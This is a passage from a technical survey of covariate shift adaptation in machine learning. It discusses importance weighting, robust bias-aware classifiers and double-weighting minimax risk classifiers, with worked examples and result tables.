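| Density ratio | 50% | 40 |
| Capped at 10 | 17% | 287 |
| Relative, a = 0.1 | 14% | 374 |
| Flattened, γ = 0.5 | 9% | 599 |
| All equal | 1% | 1,000 |

Precision improves only by giving less weight to inputs that make up half of the test population. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how differently the model would treat those inputs.

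Cortes and colleagues found in their simulation that capping the weights made no difference until it affected the largest 1%, and then it made the results worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights are correct than when they result from estimation errors. They had more success when they sorted the examples by weight, divided them into groups and gave each example its group's average weight. The model learned faster this way than with full weighting.

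In *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Kimura and Hino (2023) show that flattening and relative weighting belong to one family of paths from the training distribution to the test distribution. Flattening follows a weighted geometric mean of the two densities, and relative weighting follows a harmonic mean. One parameter determines the path and another sets the position along it. The analyst has to choose both, usually by importance-weighted cross-validation or an information criterion.

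### Whether to reweight at all

In the plant survey, the weights changed the predictions of the model that lacked a terrain feature but not those of the other model. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true p(y|x) at every input, and misspecified otherwise. Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who introduced the term covariate shift in 2000, proved that density-ratio weights are the best choice for a misspecified model in large samples, and that equal weights are the most precise for a well-specified model.

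Suppose a regression has one input, x, which is 1 for 80% of training examples and 2 for the rest, with the shares reversed at test, so the weights are again 0.25 and 4. The outcome has mean x and noise variance 1, and the model is a line through the origin. With n training examples, ordinary least squares has an expected squared error at test about 2.1/n above the minimum. The excess for weighted least squares is about 3.8/n, so it needs 1.8 times as much data to do equally well.

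Now suppose the average outcome at x = 2 is 2.2, so no line through the origin is correct. The unweighted slope tends to 1.05 and the weighted slope to 1.094, which is the best slope for the test population. Using the unweighted slope adds 0.0066 to the squared error, however large the sample. Below about 250 training examples, the unweighted fit still predicts better on average, because weighting adds more error from noise than it removes from bias.

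Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, propose a test for whether reweighting is needed. The analyst specifies which reweightings of the training inputs are plausible, such as changes in the mix of men and women, then fits an ordinary model and a robust model that minimises the highest loss under any of those reweightings. If the ordinary model's highest loss is clearly above the robust model's, no single model is best for all the plausible test populations, and reweighting may help. If the two losses are equal, reweighting is probably unnecessary, although Wen and colleagues concede that contrived exceptions exist.

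They applied the test to linear models on 11 prediction tasks and found a significant gap on three: one about liver disorders and two about cars' fuel consumption. Reweighting reduced the loss on shifted test data for these three tasks. For the other eight, it either made no significant difference or increased the loss. The fuel data are stronger evidence because the training and test cars came from different cities. For the liver data, Wen and colleagues created the shift themselves by favouring test examples that their robust model predicted badly. Switching from linear models to more flexible ones removed all three gaps, so a better model can be an alternative to reweighting. Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009), in *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching*, found that kernel mean matching helped most when the fitted model was simpler than the data warranted.

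Sugiyama and colleagues answer that a very complex model has high variance, so the analyst must choose a model of moderate complexity. Ordinary cross-validation chooses the complexity that suits the training population, so in their view the density ratio is still needed to choose the model, even if the final fit does not use it.

### When ordinary maximum likelihood is optimal

Shimodaira's result for well-specified models compares only weighted versions of maximum likelihood, and only in large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, remove both limits. With n training examples and d parameters, they prove that the excess test log loss of ordinary maximum likelihood is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most a constant times

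Tr(I_te I_tr⁻¹) ln(d/δ)/n.

I_tr and I_te are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely an example from each population determines the parameters. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the regression through the origin, the two matrices are the average of x² in each population, 1.6 and 3.4. Their ratio is about 2.1, which matches the excess error above.

The result requires a well-specified model whose log loss has a bounded third derivative at all training and test inputs. The training loss must have a single local minimum, and its slope and curvature at the true parameters must be close to their expected values. The number of training examples, n, must also exceed a threshold. In a logistic regression example from Ge and colleagues, that threshold is of order d⁴(1 + r⁶), where d is the input dimension and r is the size of the shift. With d = 100 and no shift,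 the threshold is on the order of 100 million, though they say it may be much larger than necessary.

They then prove, under similar conditions, that every method has an expected excess loss of at least Tr(I_te I_tr⁻¹)/(50n) for some true parameters in the set considered. This bound holds for fixed input distributions, so it applies even to methods that know the density ratio exactly. Ordinary maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, and other methods can improve on its worst-case rate only by those factors.

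The theorem does not require bounded weights, or even a finite E[w²]. For example, in linear regression with a single input whose standard deviation is 1 in training and 10 at test, E[w²] is infinite, so the bounds for importance weighting do not apply. But the ratio of Fisher informations is only 100, so ordinary least squares needs about 100 times as much data as it would without the shift. It succeeds because the line it learns near the centre is also correct far away, which is not guaranteed when the model is misspecified.

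Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer even though the weighted version converges to the best model for the test population. If the weights are bounded and conditions like those above hold, the weighted version's excess loss also shrinks like 1/n, with the constant Tr(G H⁻¹) in place of the ratio of Fisher informations. H is the expected curvature of the loss under the test distribution, and G is the expectation, under the training distribution, of the squared weight times the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. They also prove that no method has a faster rate on one specially constructed problem, a much weaker result than the one they prove for well-specified models.

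In maximum-entropy terms, a classifier is well specified if the true p(y|x) is a Gibbs distribution with the chosen default and features. Adding features brings the model closer to being well specified. The theorem does not cover the penalty that margins add, so the answer can differ for flexible kernel methods, which need a penalty. Ge and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright that, with bounded density ratios, an unweighted fit with the right penalty is minimax optimal for many kernels. When the ratios may be unbounded but E[w²] is finite, weighting by capped ratios is minimax optimal instead.

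Ge and colleagues suggest that large neural networks are flexible enough to count as approximately well specified, but they argue for this rather than test it. Flexibility also weakens the effect of weights more directly. If a network can reach zero loss on every training example, doing so minimises the weighted loss for any positive weights, so the weights can matter only through a penalty, early stopping or the path that training takes. Even with a small weighted loss, the network may be wrong at inputs that training rarely covers, because many networks can fit the same training examples and disagree elsewhere.

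### With some labelled test examples

Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, consider the case where the analyst also has labels for n test examples. The analyst gives the test sample a total weight of α and the m training examples a total weight of 1 − α, rather than weighting inputs individually. The analyst then fits a support vector machine, a classifier that penalises examples on the wrong side of its decision boundary or too close to it.

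Under covariate shift, mixing the samples changes how much an error at a given x counts, but not which label is more likely there. Each unit of excess loss at x in the mixture corresponds to 1/(α + (1 − α)p_tr(x)/p_te(x)) units at test, where p_tr(x)/p_te(x) is the inverse of the density ratio. With α = 1/2 in the plant survey, this factor is 0.4 in the valleys and 1.6 in the uplands. It is at most 1/α, even where there is no training data, whereas density-ratio weights can be arbitrarily large.

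Chen and Feng also consider changes in p(y|x). In one class of problems, both populations have the same inputs but different straight boundaries between the labels. The density ratio is 1 everywhere, so importance weighting would do nothing. They prove that the best achievable worst-case error is of order

1/(n + m·s²/(1 + m·τ²)),

where s is the strength of the training signal in the direction of the test boundary and τ bounds how far the training signal tilts away from it. If s = 1 and τ = 0.1, then 100 training examples are worth about 50 labelled test examples, 10,000 are worth about 99, and no number is worth more than 100. A procedure that checks its fit against labelled test data comes within a logarithmic factor of this error without knowing s or τ. It also stays within such a factor of training on the test sample alone, even when the training data are misleading.

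Reweighting cannot make use of some informative training data. In another class of problems, the training labels are usually the opposite of the correct test labels, so an analyst who knows this could reverse them. A support vector machine with non-negative weights can change how much each label counts but cannot reverse it. Chen and Feng prove that if n is at most half of m, the lowest worst-case error such machines can achieve with any choice of weights is exponentially larger than that of unrestricted methods.

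## Lowering confidence where training data are thin

Importance weighting gives the most influence to training examples from regions where training data are scarce, so its predictions there can be both confident and unstable. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) proposes a maximum-entropy classifier that weights all training examples equally. It moves its predictions towards a default distribution at inputs that are common at test but rare in training.

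### The game and its solution

The classifier comes from a variant of the forecasting game behind maximum entropy. A forecaster chooses p̂(y|x), and an adversary then chooses the true label probabilities p(y|x). The forecaster's loss is the expected log loss on test inputs,

Σ_x p_te(x) Σ_y p(y|x) (−ln p̂(y|x)),

but the adversary only has to reproduce the feature averages measured in training:

Σ_x p_tr(x) Σ_y p(y|x) f_j(x,y) = f̃_j for every feature j.

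The adversary is therefore almost free to choose the labels at inputs that seldom occur in training, because those labels hardly affect the averages.

The loss is convex in p̂ and linear in p, so the order of play does not change the result. If the adversary moved first, the forecaster's best reply would be to copy p, and the loss would be the average entropy of p(y|x) over the test inputs. The adversary would maximize this entropy, so the solution is the label distribution with the highest conditional entropy on test inputs among those that match the training averages.

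To find it, attach a multiplier θ_j to each moment constraint and another, μ(x), to the requirement that the label probabilities at x sum to one. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to p(y|x) to zero gives

−p_te(x)(ln p(y|x) + 1) + p_tr(x) θ·f(x,y) + μ(x) = 0.

Dividing by p_te(x) and normalising yields

p(y|x) = exp[(p_tr(x)/p_te(x)) θ·f(x,y)] / Z_θ(x).

In importance weighting, the weight multiplied both the objective and the constraints, so it cancelled. Here the objective contains p_te and the constraints contain p_tr, so the inverse density ratio, r(x) = p_tr(x)/p_te(x), stays in the exponent. A confident prediction at x helps to satisfy the constraints in proportion to p_tr(x) but reduces the entropy in the objective in proportion to p_te(x). The solution is therefore most confident where r(x) is large.

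The guarantee follows from the same cancellation. The log loss of the solution at (x,y) is ln Z_θ(x) − r(x)θ·f(x,y). When we average it over test inputs, p_te(x)r(x) becomes p_tr(x), so the labels affect the expected loss only through the training averages of f. The classifier therefore has the same expected test loss under every label distribution that matches those averages, and this loss equals the entropy of its predictions on test inputs. With margins on the constraints, the loss is at most that entropy. We can estimate this entropy from unlabelled test inputs, and with two classes it cannot exceed 1 bit, the loss from predicting 50% everywhere. These results require the correct r(x) and true averages within the margins.

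### What the ratio does to a prediction

With two labels, let d be the difference between their scores, θ·f(x,1) − θ·f(x,0). The predicted probability of label 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−r(x)d)). The table shows how r(x) changes this probability when d is 2. The last column gives the expected log loss at that input if the true probability of label 1 is 0.88.

| Inverse ratio p_tr/p_te | Predicted probability | Log loss in bits |
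| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 1.72 |

In the last row the classifier is badly overconfident. If the ratio is correct, such inputs are five times rarer at test than in training, so they contribute little to the average test loss. But if an analyst overestimates r(x) at a common input, the loss there is the full 1.72 bits. In this example, overestimating the ratio fivefold adds about 1.2 bits of loss, while underestimating it tenfold adds about 0.4. Liu and Ziebart limited the ratios in their experiments for this reason.

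The features determine how much freedom the adversary has, whereas in logistic regression they determine how the model extrapolates. In the plant survey, r is 4 in the valleys, where the plant's true rate is 50%, and 0.25 in the uplands, where it is 10%. The table compares models that have only an intercept with models that also have a feature for terrain.

| Model | Prediction in valleys | Prediction in uplands | Test log loss in bits |
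| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unweighted, intercept only | 42% | 42% | 0.87 |
| Importance-weighted, intercept only | 18% | 18% | 0.68 |
| Robust, intercept only | 40% | 49% | 0.99 |
| Any of the three, with terrain | 50% | 10% | 0.58 |

With only an intercept, the robust model is the worst of the three. Its only information about the labels is that the plant grows at 42% of training sites, which would also be true if the plant grew at every upland site and at 27.5% of valley sites. In that case, predicting 42% everywhere would give a loss of 1.18 bits, while the robust model's loss would still be 0.99 bits. Adding the terrain feature rules out such cases, and the model then recovers the upland and valley rates exactly, whatever the ratios are.

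### Fitting the model

The multipliers θ that solve the problem also maximise the expected log likelihood on test data. This looks impossible to compute without test labels. But the derivative of the log likelihood at x contains the factor r(x), because r(x) multiplies the score, and averaging over test inputs turns p_te(x)r(x) into p_tr(x) once more. The gradient for feature j is then

f̃_j − Σ_x p_tr(x) Σ_y p̂(y|x) f_j(x,y),

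which is the measured training average minus the model's average over training inputs. The procedure is:

1. Estimate r(x) at every training input.
2. Set θ to zero.
3. Compute the model's label probabilities at every training input, using r(x) in the exponent.
4. Average the features under these probabilities, giving every training input the same weight.
5. Move θ in the direction of the gradient, allowing for the penalty that corresponds to the margins, and repeat from step 3 until the gradient is close to zero.

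The problem is convex, so these steps lead to the best θ. Because the averages are unweighted, their sampling error is the same as it would be without a shift, and the analyst can set the margins from the training sample size. Importance weighting can let a few heavily weighted examples dominate the fit, which cannot happen here.

*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) bounds the worst-case test loss of this procedure. With m training examples, n features and a penalised objective whose curvature is at least M, that loss exceeds its minimum by at most n ln(2n/δ)/(4Mm), with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound contains no density ratios, but it assumes that the analyst knows them exactly. The minimum worst-case loss may also be little better than the loss from guessing.

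### Where the default comes in

At an input with no training support, r(x) is zero and the prediction is uniform. This is because the default distribution, which here means a distribution over labels given the input, is uniform. An analyst can choose another default, often called a base distribution in this literature, and score the forecaster by the improvement over it. The solution becomes

p(y|x) = p0(y|x) exp[r(x) θ·f(x,y)] / Z_θ(x),

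and the prediction falls back on p0(y|x) where training data run out.

This default has more influence than the one in logistic regression, where an unpenalised intercept cancels any constant default. In the robust model, r(x) also multiplies the intercept, so no single intercept value can cancel the default at all inputs. In the plant survey, if an ecologist expects the plant at 10% of sites and uses that as the default, the intercept-only model predicts 50% in the valleys and 11% in the uplands, almost exactly the true rates. With a default of 90%, it predicts 30% and 88%, and its test loss is 2.45 bits. This is lower than the default's loss of 2.75 bits, as guaranteed, but much higher than the loss of a uniform forecast.

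For numerical outcomes the analyst has to choose a base distribution, since no probability distribution is uniform over all real numbers. *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to this case. In the formulation, as restated in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019), the forecaster minimises the expected value of −ln(p̂(y|x)/p0(y|x)) on test inputs, while the adversary must keep each feature's training average within a margin of the measured one. The solution has the form just given.

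If the base is a normal distribution with mean μ0 and variance σ0², and the features are y² and y multiplied by functions φ(x), every prediction is normal too. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, write out its mean and variance. In slightly simplified notation, with fitted parameters a and b,

1/σ²(x) = 1/σ0² + r(x)a,

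μ(x) = σ²(x)(μ0/σ0² + r(x) b·φ(x)).

The predicted mean is thus a weighted average of the base mean and the fitted regression b·φ(x)/a. Suppose the base has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, a = 1, and the regression gives 10 at some input. With r = 1, the predicted mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 0.9. With r = 0.1, the predicted mean is 2.9 and the standard deviation is 1.7.

Liu, Shi and colleagues used these standard deviations to decide how fast a simulated drone could land. The drone began with slow landings, and after each one the program refitted its model of the air forces near the ground. It then chose the fastest landing that would keep the touchdown speed within a limit even with an error proportional to the largest predicted standard deviation. The drone landed faster with this method than with Gaussian processes, a standard method for such problems.

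Their theoretical error bound is less reliable. The proof assumes that |y² − ŷ²| is always at least as large as the squared error (y − ŷ)², but for y = 1 and ŷ = −1 the first is 0 and the second is 4. The bound also multiplies everything by the largest density ratio, so it isn't useful where training data are almost absent. For test inputs without training support, Guo and colleagues add a separate term equal to the share of such inputs in the test population times a bound on the base's expected squared error, so only a careful choice of base protects against large errors there.

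### The first experiments

Liu and Ziebart tested the robust classifier in 2014 on four public data sets, which they reduced to two classes each. The tasks were to recognise poisonous mushrooms, acceptable cars, winning positions in tic-tac-toe and recommended nursery applications. For each task they drew 50 biased training samples and measured the log loss on unbiased test samples. The robust classifier's loss was significantly below 1 bit, the loss of a uniform forecast, on all four tasks. Logistic regression, with or without importance weights, had a loss significantly above 1 bit on the first three tasks but beat the robust classifier on the nursery task.

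*Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In their reply to the reviewers, Liu and Ziebart supplied figures from additional runs with unbiased test samples, which NeurIPS published with the reviews.

| Task | Robust | Importance-weighted | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nursery | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Car | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
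| Mushroom | 0.95 | 2.98 | 3.90 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

One reviewer objected that the method was in most cases only slightly better than a uniform forecast, and asked whether the artificial shifts had made the tasks too hard. The objection has some force, since the method's score of 0.95 bits on Mushroom is what a forecaster would get by giving the correct label a probability of 52% every time. Liu and Ziebart replied that even a slight improvement on a uniform forecast was difficult, given how the other methods had done, and that real systems need predictors that can output "I don't know", for example to decide which labels to collect next.

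The comparison also depends on the penalties on the weights. Liu and Ziebart say they gave the other methods the best penalty they found. But a heavy enough penalty sets all the weights to zero, which makes the loss of any of these classifiers exactly 1 bit, so losses such as 3.90 reflect too light a penalty as much as a defect of logistic regression. The robust classifier needed only a mild penalty, which is an advantage when there are no test labels for tuning.

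On Nursery, the pattern in the training data also held in the test data, so lowering confidence discarded useful information. The analyst could not have known this in advance from the unlabelled inputs.

### Reweighting as a special case

Liu and Ziebart also proved that importance weighting is a special case of their game. Their 2017 paper develops this into a range of methods between the two. The analyst chooses a generalisation distribution, p_gen(x), which describes the inputs to which the training averages should apply. The constraints become

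Σ_x p_gen(x) Σ_y p(y|x) f_j(x,y) = the training average of (p_gen(x)/p_tr(x)) f_j(x,y),

and the ratio in the exponent becomes p_gen(x)/p_te(x). If p_gen is the training distribution, this is the robust classifier. If it is the test distribution, the ratio in the exponent is 1, the averages carry the usual importance weights, and the solution is importance-weighted logistic regression.

Liu and Ziebart say that reweighting results from a very strong assumption, that training statistics generalise fully to the test distribution. Under covariate shift, however, weighted averages are unbiased estimates of test averages if the density ratios are correct and the training distribution covers every test input. When those conditions hold, the assumption is doubtful mainly because the sample may be too small to estimate the averages well.

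An intermediate generalisation distribution weights the examples less unevenly than full reweighting and keeps some of the robust model's caution. In the plant survey, a distribution with equal shares of valleys and uplands changes the weights from 0.25 and 4 to 0.625 and 2.5. The intercept-only model then has a test loss of 0.92 bits, compared with 0.99 for the robust model and 0.68 for full reweighting. In a simulated example with noisy labels, Liu and Ziebart broadened the generalisation distribution in steps from the training distribution to the test distribution. The test loss fell at first, then rose at the last step, which was full reweighting. They concluded that the balance between reweighting and caution matters, but the best balance depends on the test labels.

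### Making the predictions less cautious

Liu and Ziebart acknowledge in the 2017 paper that the original method can be too conservative when there are many inputs. Differences between the training and test distributions accumulate across inputs, so r(x) can be close to zero at most test points, which makes the predictions there nearly uniform.

Adding richer features is one way to reduce excess uncertainty, since each additional constraint leaves the adversary less freedom. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) shows this in a simulation where a straight line separates the two classes, apart from noise. Moving from first-order to third-order features lowered the entropy of the test predictions from 0.93 to 0.73 bits and the log loss from 0.74 to 0.53. Logistic regression would gain nothing from higher-order features here, but the robust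 classifier uses them to constrain the possible labels where the training and test populations overlap.

They then use kernels to supply very many features. With a universal kernel, they prove that the classifier's error rate converges to the lowest possible one if the ratio is exact and every input can occur in both populations. Results on finite samples were mixed. On a task with four types of vehicle, where a uniform forecast loses 2 bits, the kernel version lost 1.92 and the original 1.94. Kernel logistic regression lost 16.4 bits without weights and 87.7 with them. On handwritten 3s and 8s with noise added to the test images, the kernel version lost 0.39 bits, compared with 0.48 for the original and 0.41 for weighted kernel logistic regression. Kernels therefore helped where the original model's predictions on the test inputs were already informative, and they made little difference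 on the vehicle task, where the predictions stayed close to uniform.

Feature views, from Liu and Ziebart's 2017 paper, address the accumulation of differences. Suppose one input has shifted a lot and another has hardly shifted. The original method multiplies the scores of both by their joint ratio. With feature views, the second input's score is multiplied by the ratio for that input alone, which is close to 1, so its pattern carries over to the test population almost in full. But the constraint for the second input then requires weights for how the first input is distributed given the second, which brings back some of the variance of importance weighting.

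Liu and Ziebart tried this with 100 training examples per run, treating each feature as a separate view. They classed a feature as generalisable if its training and test distributions differed by less than a fixed threshold.

| Task | Uniform forecast | Logistic regression | Importance-weighted | Robust | Robust with views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 1.58 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
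| Vertebral | 1.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 2.82 | 2.59 | 1.82 | 1.68 |
| Spam | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.97 | 1.80 | 0.85 |

Feature views had the lowest log loss on every task, although the improvement on Seed was not statistically significant. They also helped when Liu and Ziebart trained a document classifier on one pair of languages and tested it on a pair that shared only one language with the first. The original method's log loss on this test was 2.4 to 2.5 bits, barely better than the 2.6 bits of a uniform forecast over six topics. Feature views reduced the loss to between 1.7 and 2.0 bits.

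The same paper replaces log loss with other losses, such as the share of wrong labels. The solution then has no simple exponential form, and the analyst uses linear programming to solve a small game between forecaster and adversary at each input. This version was more accurate than support vector machines on four tasks, with 75.7% against 72.4% on Spam, for example. The weighted and unweighted support vector machines had the same average accuracy to three decimals on all four tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence about reweighting.

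### When the ratio is an estimate

On Spam, the original method had a loss of 1.80 bits, although its expected loss with two classes should not exceed 1 bit. Either the estimated ratios or the training averages must have been far off, which is plausible with 57 features and 100 examples. The method avoids weighting the training examples by a ratio, but it still needs one at every input where it makes a prediction. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart leave robustness to inaccurate ratios for future work.

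Guo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this problem. They used records of decisions made under an old rule to estimate how well a new rule would perform. Each input consisted of a situation and the action taken in it, and both the mix of situations and the choice of actions could shift. They compared several methods of predicting the reward across 1,260 conditions built from nine classification data sets. The table shows the number of conditions in which estimators based on each method had the lowest error.

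| Basis of the estimators | Ratio known | Ratio estimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance weights alone | 40 | 60 |
| Ordinary regression | 148 | 265 |
| Robust regression, ratio set to 1 | 93 | 84 |
| Robust regression, ratio for actions only | 372 | 690 |
| Robust regression, full ratio | 607 | 161 |

When Guo and colleagues knew the ratios, the full ratio performed best most often. When they had to estimate them, it performed best in only 161 conditions, while the ratio that ignored the shift in situations did so in 690. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the distribution of situations, which is usually harder to estimate than how the old rule chose its actions. The simpler ratio was wrong in principle, but its errors did less damage than those in a poor estimate of the full ratio.

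## Weighting training and test examples together

Importance weighting becomes unstable where the density ratio is large, and the robust classifier can become overconfident where the ratio is small. In *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023) propose a minimax risk classifier that combines the weights from both methods and limits their size.

### Minimax risk classifiers

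A minimax risk classifier has the lowest worst-case expected loss over all distributions whose feature averages lie within the margins around the measured averages. Logistic regression is the special case with log loss and the inputs fixed at their training frequencies. Other minimax risk classifiers use a different loss or don't fix the input frequencies. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that for a broad class of losses, the lowest worst-case loss equals the highest entropy of any distribution in that set, where entropy means the lowest expected loss achievable by someone who knows the distribution.

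Suppose an analyst knows only that 90% of messages are legitimate, give or take five percentage points. Under log loss, the classifier gives each message an 85% probability of being legitimate, because that is the highest-entropy value within the margin. Under 0–1 loss, which counts wrong labels, it marks every message as legitimate. Its error rate could then be from 5% to 15%, so its minimax risk is 15%.

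Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, show how to compute both ends of this range for any classifier. Training gives the upper end, and solving a second convex problem gives the lower end. Both are valid only if the set contains the true distribution. A set that fixes the inputs at those in the training sample almost never contains it, so Mazuelas et al. leave the input frequencies free.

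With two labels and 0–1 loss, the classifier picks label 1 with probability 1/2 + s(x), cut off at 0 and 1, where the score s(x) is linear in the features. Analysts usually prefer to always pick the more likely label. This at most doubles the error rate, and Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025) report in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* that it often reduces the error rate in practice.

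Leaving the input frequencies free does not correct for covariate shift, because the worst case then covers only mixes of inputs with the measured averages. The test population may have different averages, so the analyst needs estimates of the test averages.

### Two weights for each input

Segovia-Martín and colleagues choose a cap C and define a training weight β and a test weight α:

β(x) = min(p_te(x)/p_tr(x), C),

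α(x) = min(C·p_tr(x)/p_te(x), 1).

Here β is a weight, although it stood for a margin earlier. At every x, α(x)p_te(x) and β(x)p_tr(x) both equal min(p_te(x), C·p_tr(x)). The table compares these weights, for C = 5, with those of the two older methods.

| Density ratio | Importance weighting | Robust classifier | Double weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | β = 20, α = 1 | β = 1, α = 0.05 | β = 5, α = 0.25 |
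| 0.5 | β = 0.5, α = 1 | β = 1, α = 2 | β = 0.5, α = 1 |

The moment constraints use both weights:

Σ_x p_te(x) α(x) Σ_y p(y|x) f_j(x,y) = the training average of β(x) f_j(x,y), within a margin.

Because the two products are equal, the right side is an unbiased estimate of the left side's true value. Capping the training weights alone would bias the estimate. If inputs with a ratio of 20 make up 1% of the training population and 20% of the test population, a cap of 5 counts them as only 5% of the test population. Double weighting also reduces their weight on the test side to a quarter, so they count as 5% on both sides.

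Under log loss, the solution is

p(y|x) = exp(α(x) θ·f(x,y)) / Z_θ(x).

Under 0–1 loss with two labels, α(x) multiplies the score. If s(x) is 0.4, the classifier picks label 1 with probability 0.9 where α = 1 and 0.6 where α = 0.25. As α approaches zero, predictions return to the default distribution, which here is uniform over labels given the input. Since α multiplies every label's score equally, it does not change which label scores highest. An analyst who needs only labels can therefore classify a new input without knowing its α.

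Neither population has to cover the other. An input that never occurs in training has α = 0, and one that never occurs at test has β = 0.

Double weighting also corresponds to one choice of Liu and Ziebart's generalisation distribution, which describes the inputs to which the training averages should apply. This choice is proportional to min(p_te, C·p_tr). Segovia-Martín and colleagues add a way to estimate the weights from samples and a rule for choosing the cap C.

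### What the smaller error costs

No training weight exceeds C, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in the weighted averages. For a feature between −1 and 1 and n training examples, the error is at most

C√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Importance weighting has the largest density ratio, B, in place of C. Segovia-Martín and colleagues set C = B/√D, which gives the same bound as importance weighting with D times as many examples. If B = 20 and D = 16, then C = 5. At 95% confidence, 1,000 training examples give an error of at most 0.43, and importance weighting would need 16,000 to guarantee the same.

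This factor of 16 compares the largest weights. Effective sample size, the usual measure of precision, may improve much less. In the example where 1% of training inputs have a ratio of 20, 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 215 under importance weighting and 806 under double weighting, a 3.7-fold increase.

A smaller error in the averages does not guarantee a smaller test loss either. The bound on the test loss is R^∞ plus the error in the averages multiplied by the distance between the fitted θ and the ideal θ. R^∞ is the minimax risk that the classifier would have if the averages were exact. (The published version measures this distance by the largest difference in any single weight. With several features it should be the sum of the absolute differences, and the logarithm should include the number of features.)

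R^∞ depends on α, so changing C also changes the baseline for the classifier in the bound. In the plant survey, the density ratio is 0.25 in the valleys and 4 in the uplands, and the plant grows at 50% of valley sites and 10% of upland sites. The table shows the predictions of an intercept-only model fitted under log loss. The fit uses exact averages, so the model's test loss equals R^∞.

| Cap C | α in valleys | α in uplands | Prediction in valleys | Prediction in uplands | Test log loss in bits |
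| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 18% | 18% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 13% | 28% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 19% | 41% | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.06 | 40% | 49% | 0.99 |

The first row shows importance weighting and the last shows the robust classifier. As the cap falls, the predictions for the uplands, which make up 80% of the region, move towards 50% and the loss rises. A lower cap is worthwhile only if it removes more estimation error than it adds to R^∞. If the model had a feature for terrain, every row would give the correct 50% and 10%, so richer features reduce the amount that a lower cap adds to R^∞.

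Once the cap C is below the smallest density ratio, lowering it further does not change the predictions. Every training weight then equals C, so halving C halves the error in the averages, but θ doubles to compensate. In the bound, this still counts as a larger sample, but the second factor grows by the same proportion. Keeping α below 1 therefore does not always prevent overconfidence, because with a low enough cap the method makes exactly the same predictions as the robust classifier, including the overconfident ones.

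### Estimating the weights and fitting the model

When the analyst has samples but not the density ratio, double-weighted kernel mean matching estimates both sets of weights. Ordinary kernel mean matching estimates only the training weights. For n training inputs and t test inputs, the procedure is:

1. Choose a value of D, and find the weights that minimise ‖(1/n) Σ_i β_i Φ(x_i) − (1/t) Σ_j α_j Φ(x_j)‖², where Φ(x) is the kernel's list of features. Each β_i must lie between 0 and B/√D, each α_j must lie between 0 and 1, and the two averages must be nearly equal. The root-mean-square distance of the α_j from 1 must be at most 1 − 1/√D.
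2. Average the classifier's features over the training examples, using the weights β_i.
3. Find the narrowest margins for which some assignment of label probabilities to the test inputs satisfies the constraints. This is a linear program.
4. Fit θ by solving a convex problem, and record its minimum, which is the minimax risk.
5. Repeat for other values of D, and keep the model with the lowest minimax risk.

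The last condition in step 1 is needed because setting all the weights to zero would otherwise match the two sides perfectly. When D = 1, the condition forces every α_j to equal 1, which gives ordinary kernel mean matching.

Under log loss, the problem in step 4 is

minimise over θ: −θ·τ + (1/t) Σ_j ln Σ_y exp(α_j θ·f(x_j,y)) + Σ_k m_k|θ_k|,

where τ contains the averages from step 2 and m_k is the margin on feature k. The test inputs appear without their labels, so the analyst can solve it before collecting any. If the density ratio is known, the formulas for α and β replace step 1.

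Choosing D by the minimax risk avoids cross-validation. But the minimax risk is an upper bound on the test loss only if the margins are at least as wide as the errors in the averages. Step 3 makes the margins as narrow as possible, so the true distribution may well lie outside the set. Segovia-Martín and colleagues call the minimax risk an approximate bound when the margins are too narrow.

### Results in 21 scenarios

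Segovia-Martín and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with known densities. The inputs came from two clusters, mixed in different proportions in training and test. At one extreme, 95% of the test inputs came from a cluster that supplied 45% of the training inputs. At the other, 55% of the test inputs came from a cluster that supplied only 5% of the training inputs. Importance weighting did badly when the training inputs hardly covered part of the test population, and the robust classifier did badly in the reverse case, while double weighting adapted to both.

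They then compared error rates in 21 scenarios with real or benchmark data. Sixteen came from four standard data sets, each with four artificial shifts that favoured different inputs in training and at test. The other five came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts whose training and test sets date from different periods. Double weighting had the lowest error in 13 scenarios, tied for the lowest in four and lost in four. The table shows three of the wins and all four losses, with 0–1 loss for the double-weighted versions. "Component" means a shift along the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most.

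| Scenario | Kernel mean matching | Relative weighting | Double weighting, D = 1 | Double weighting, D chosen |
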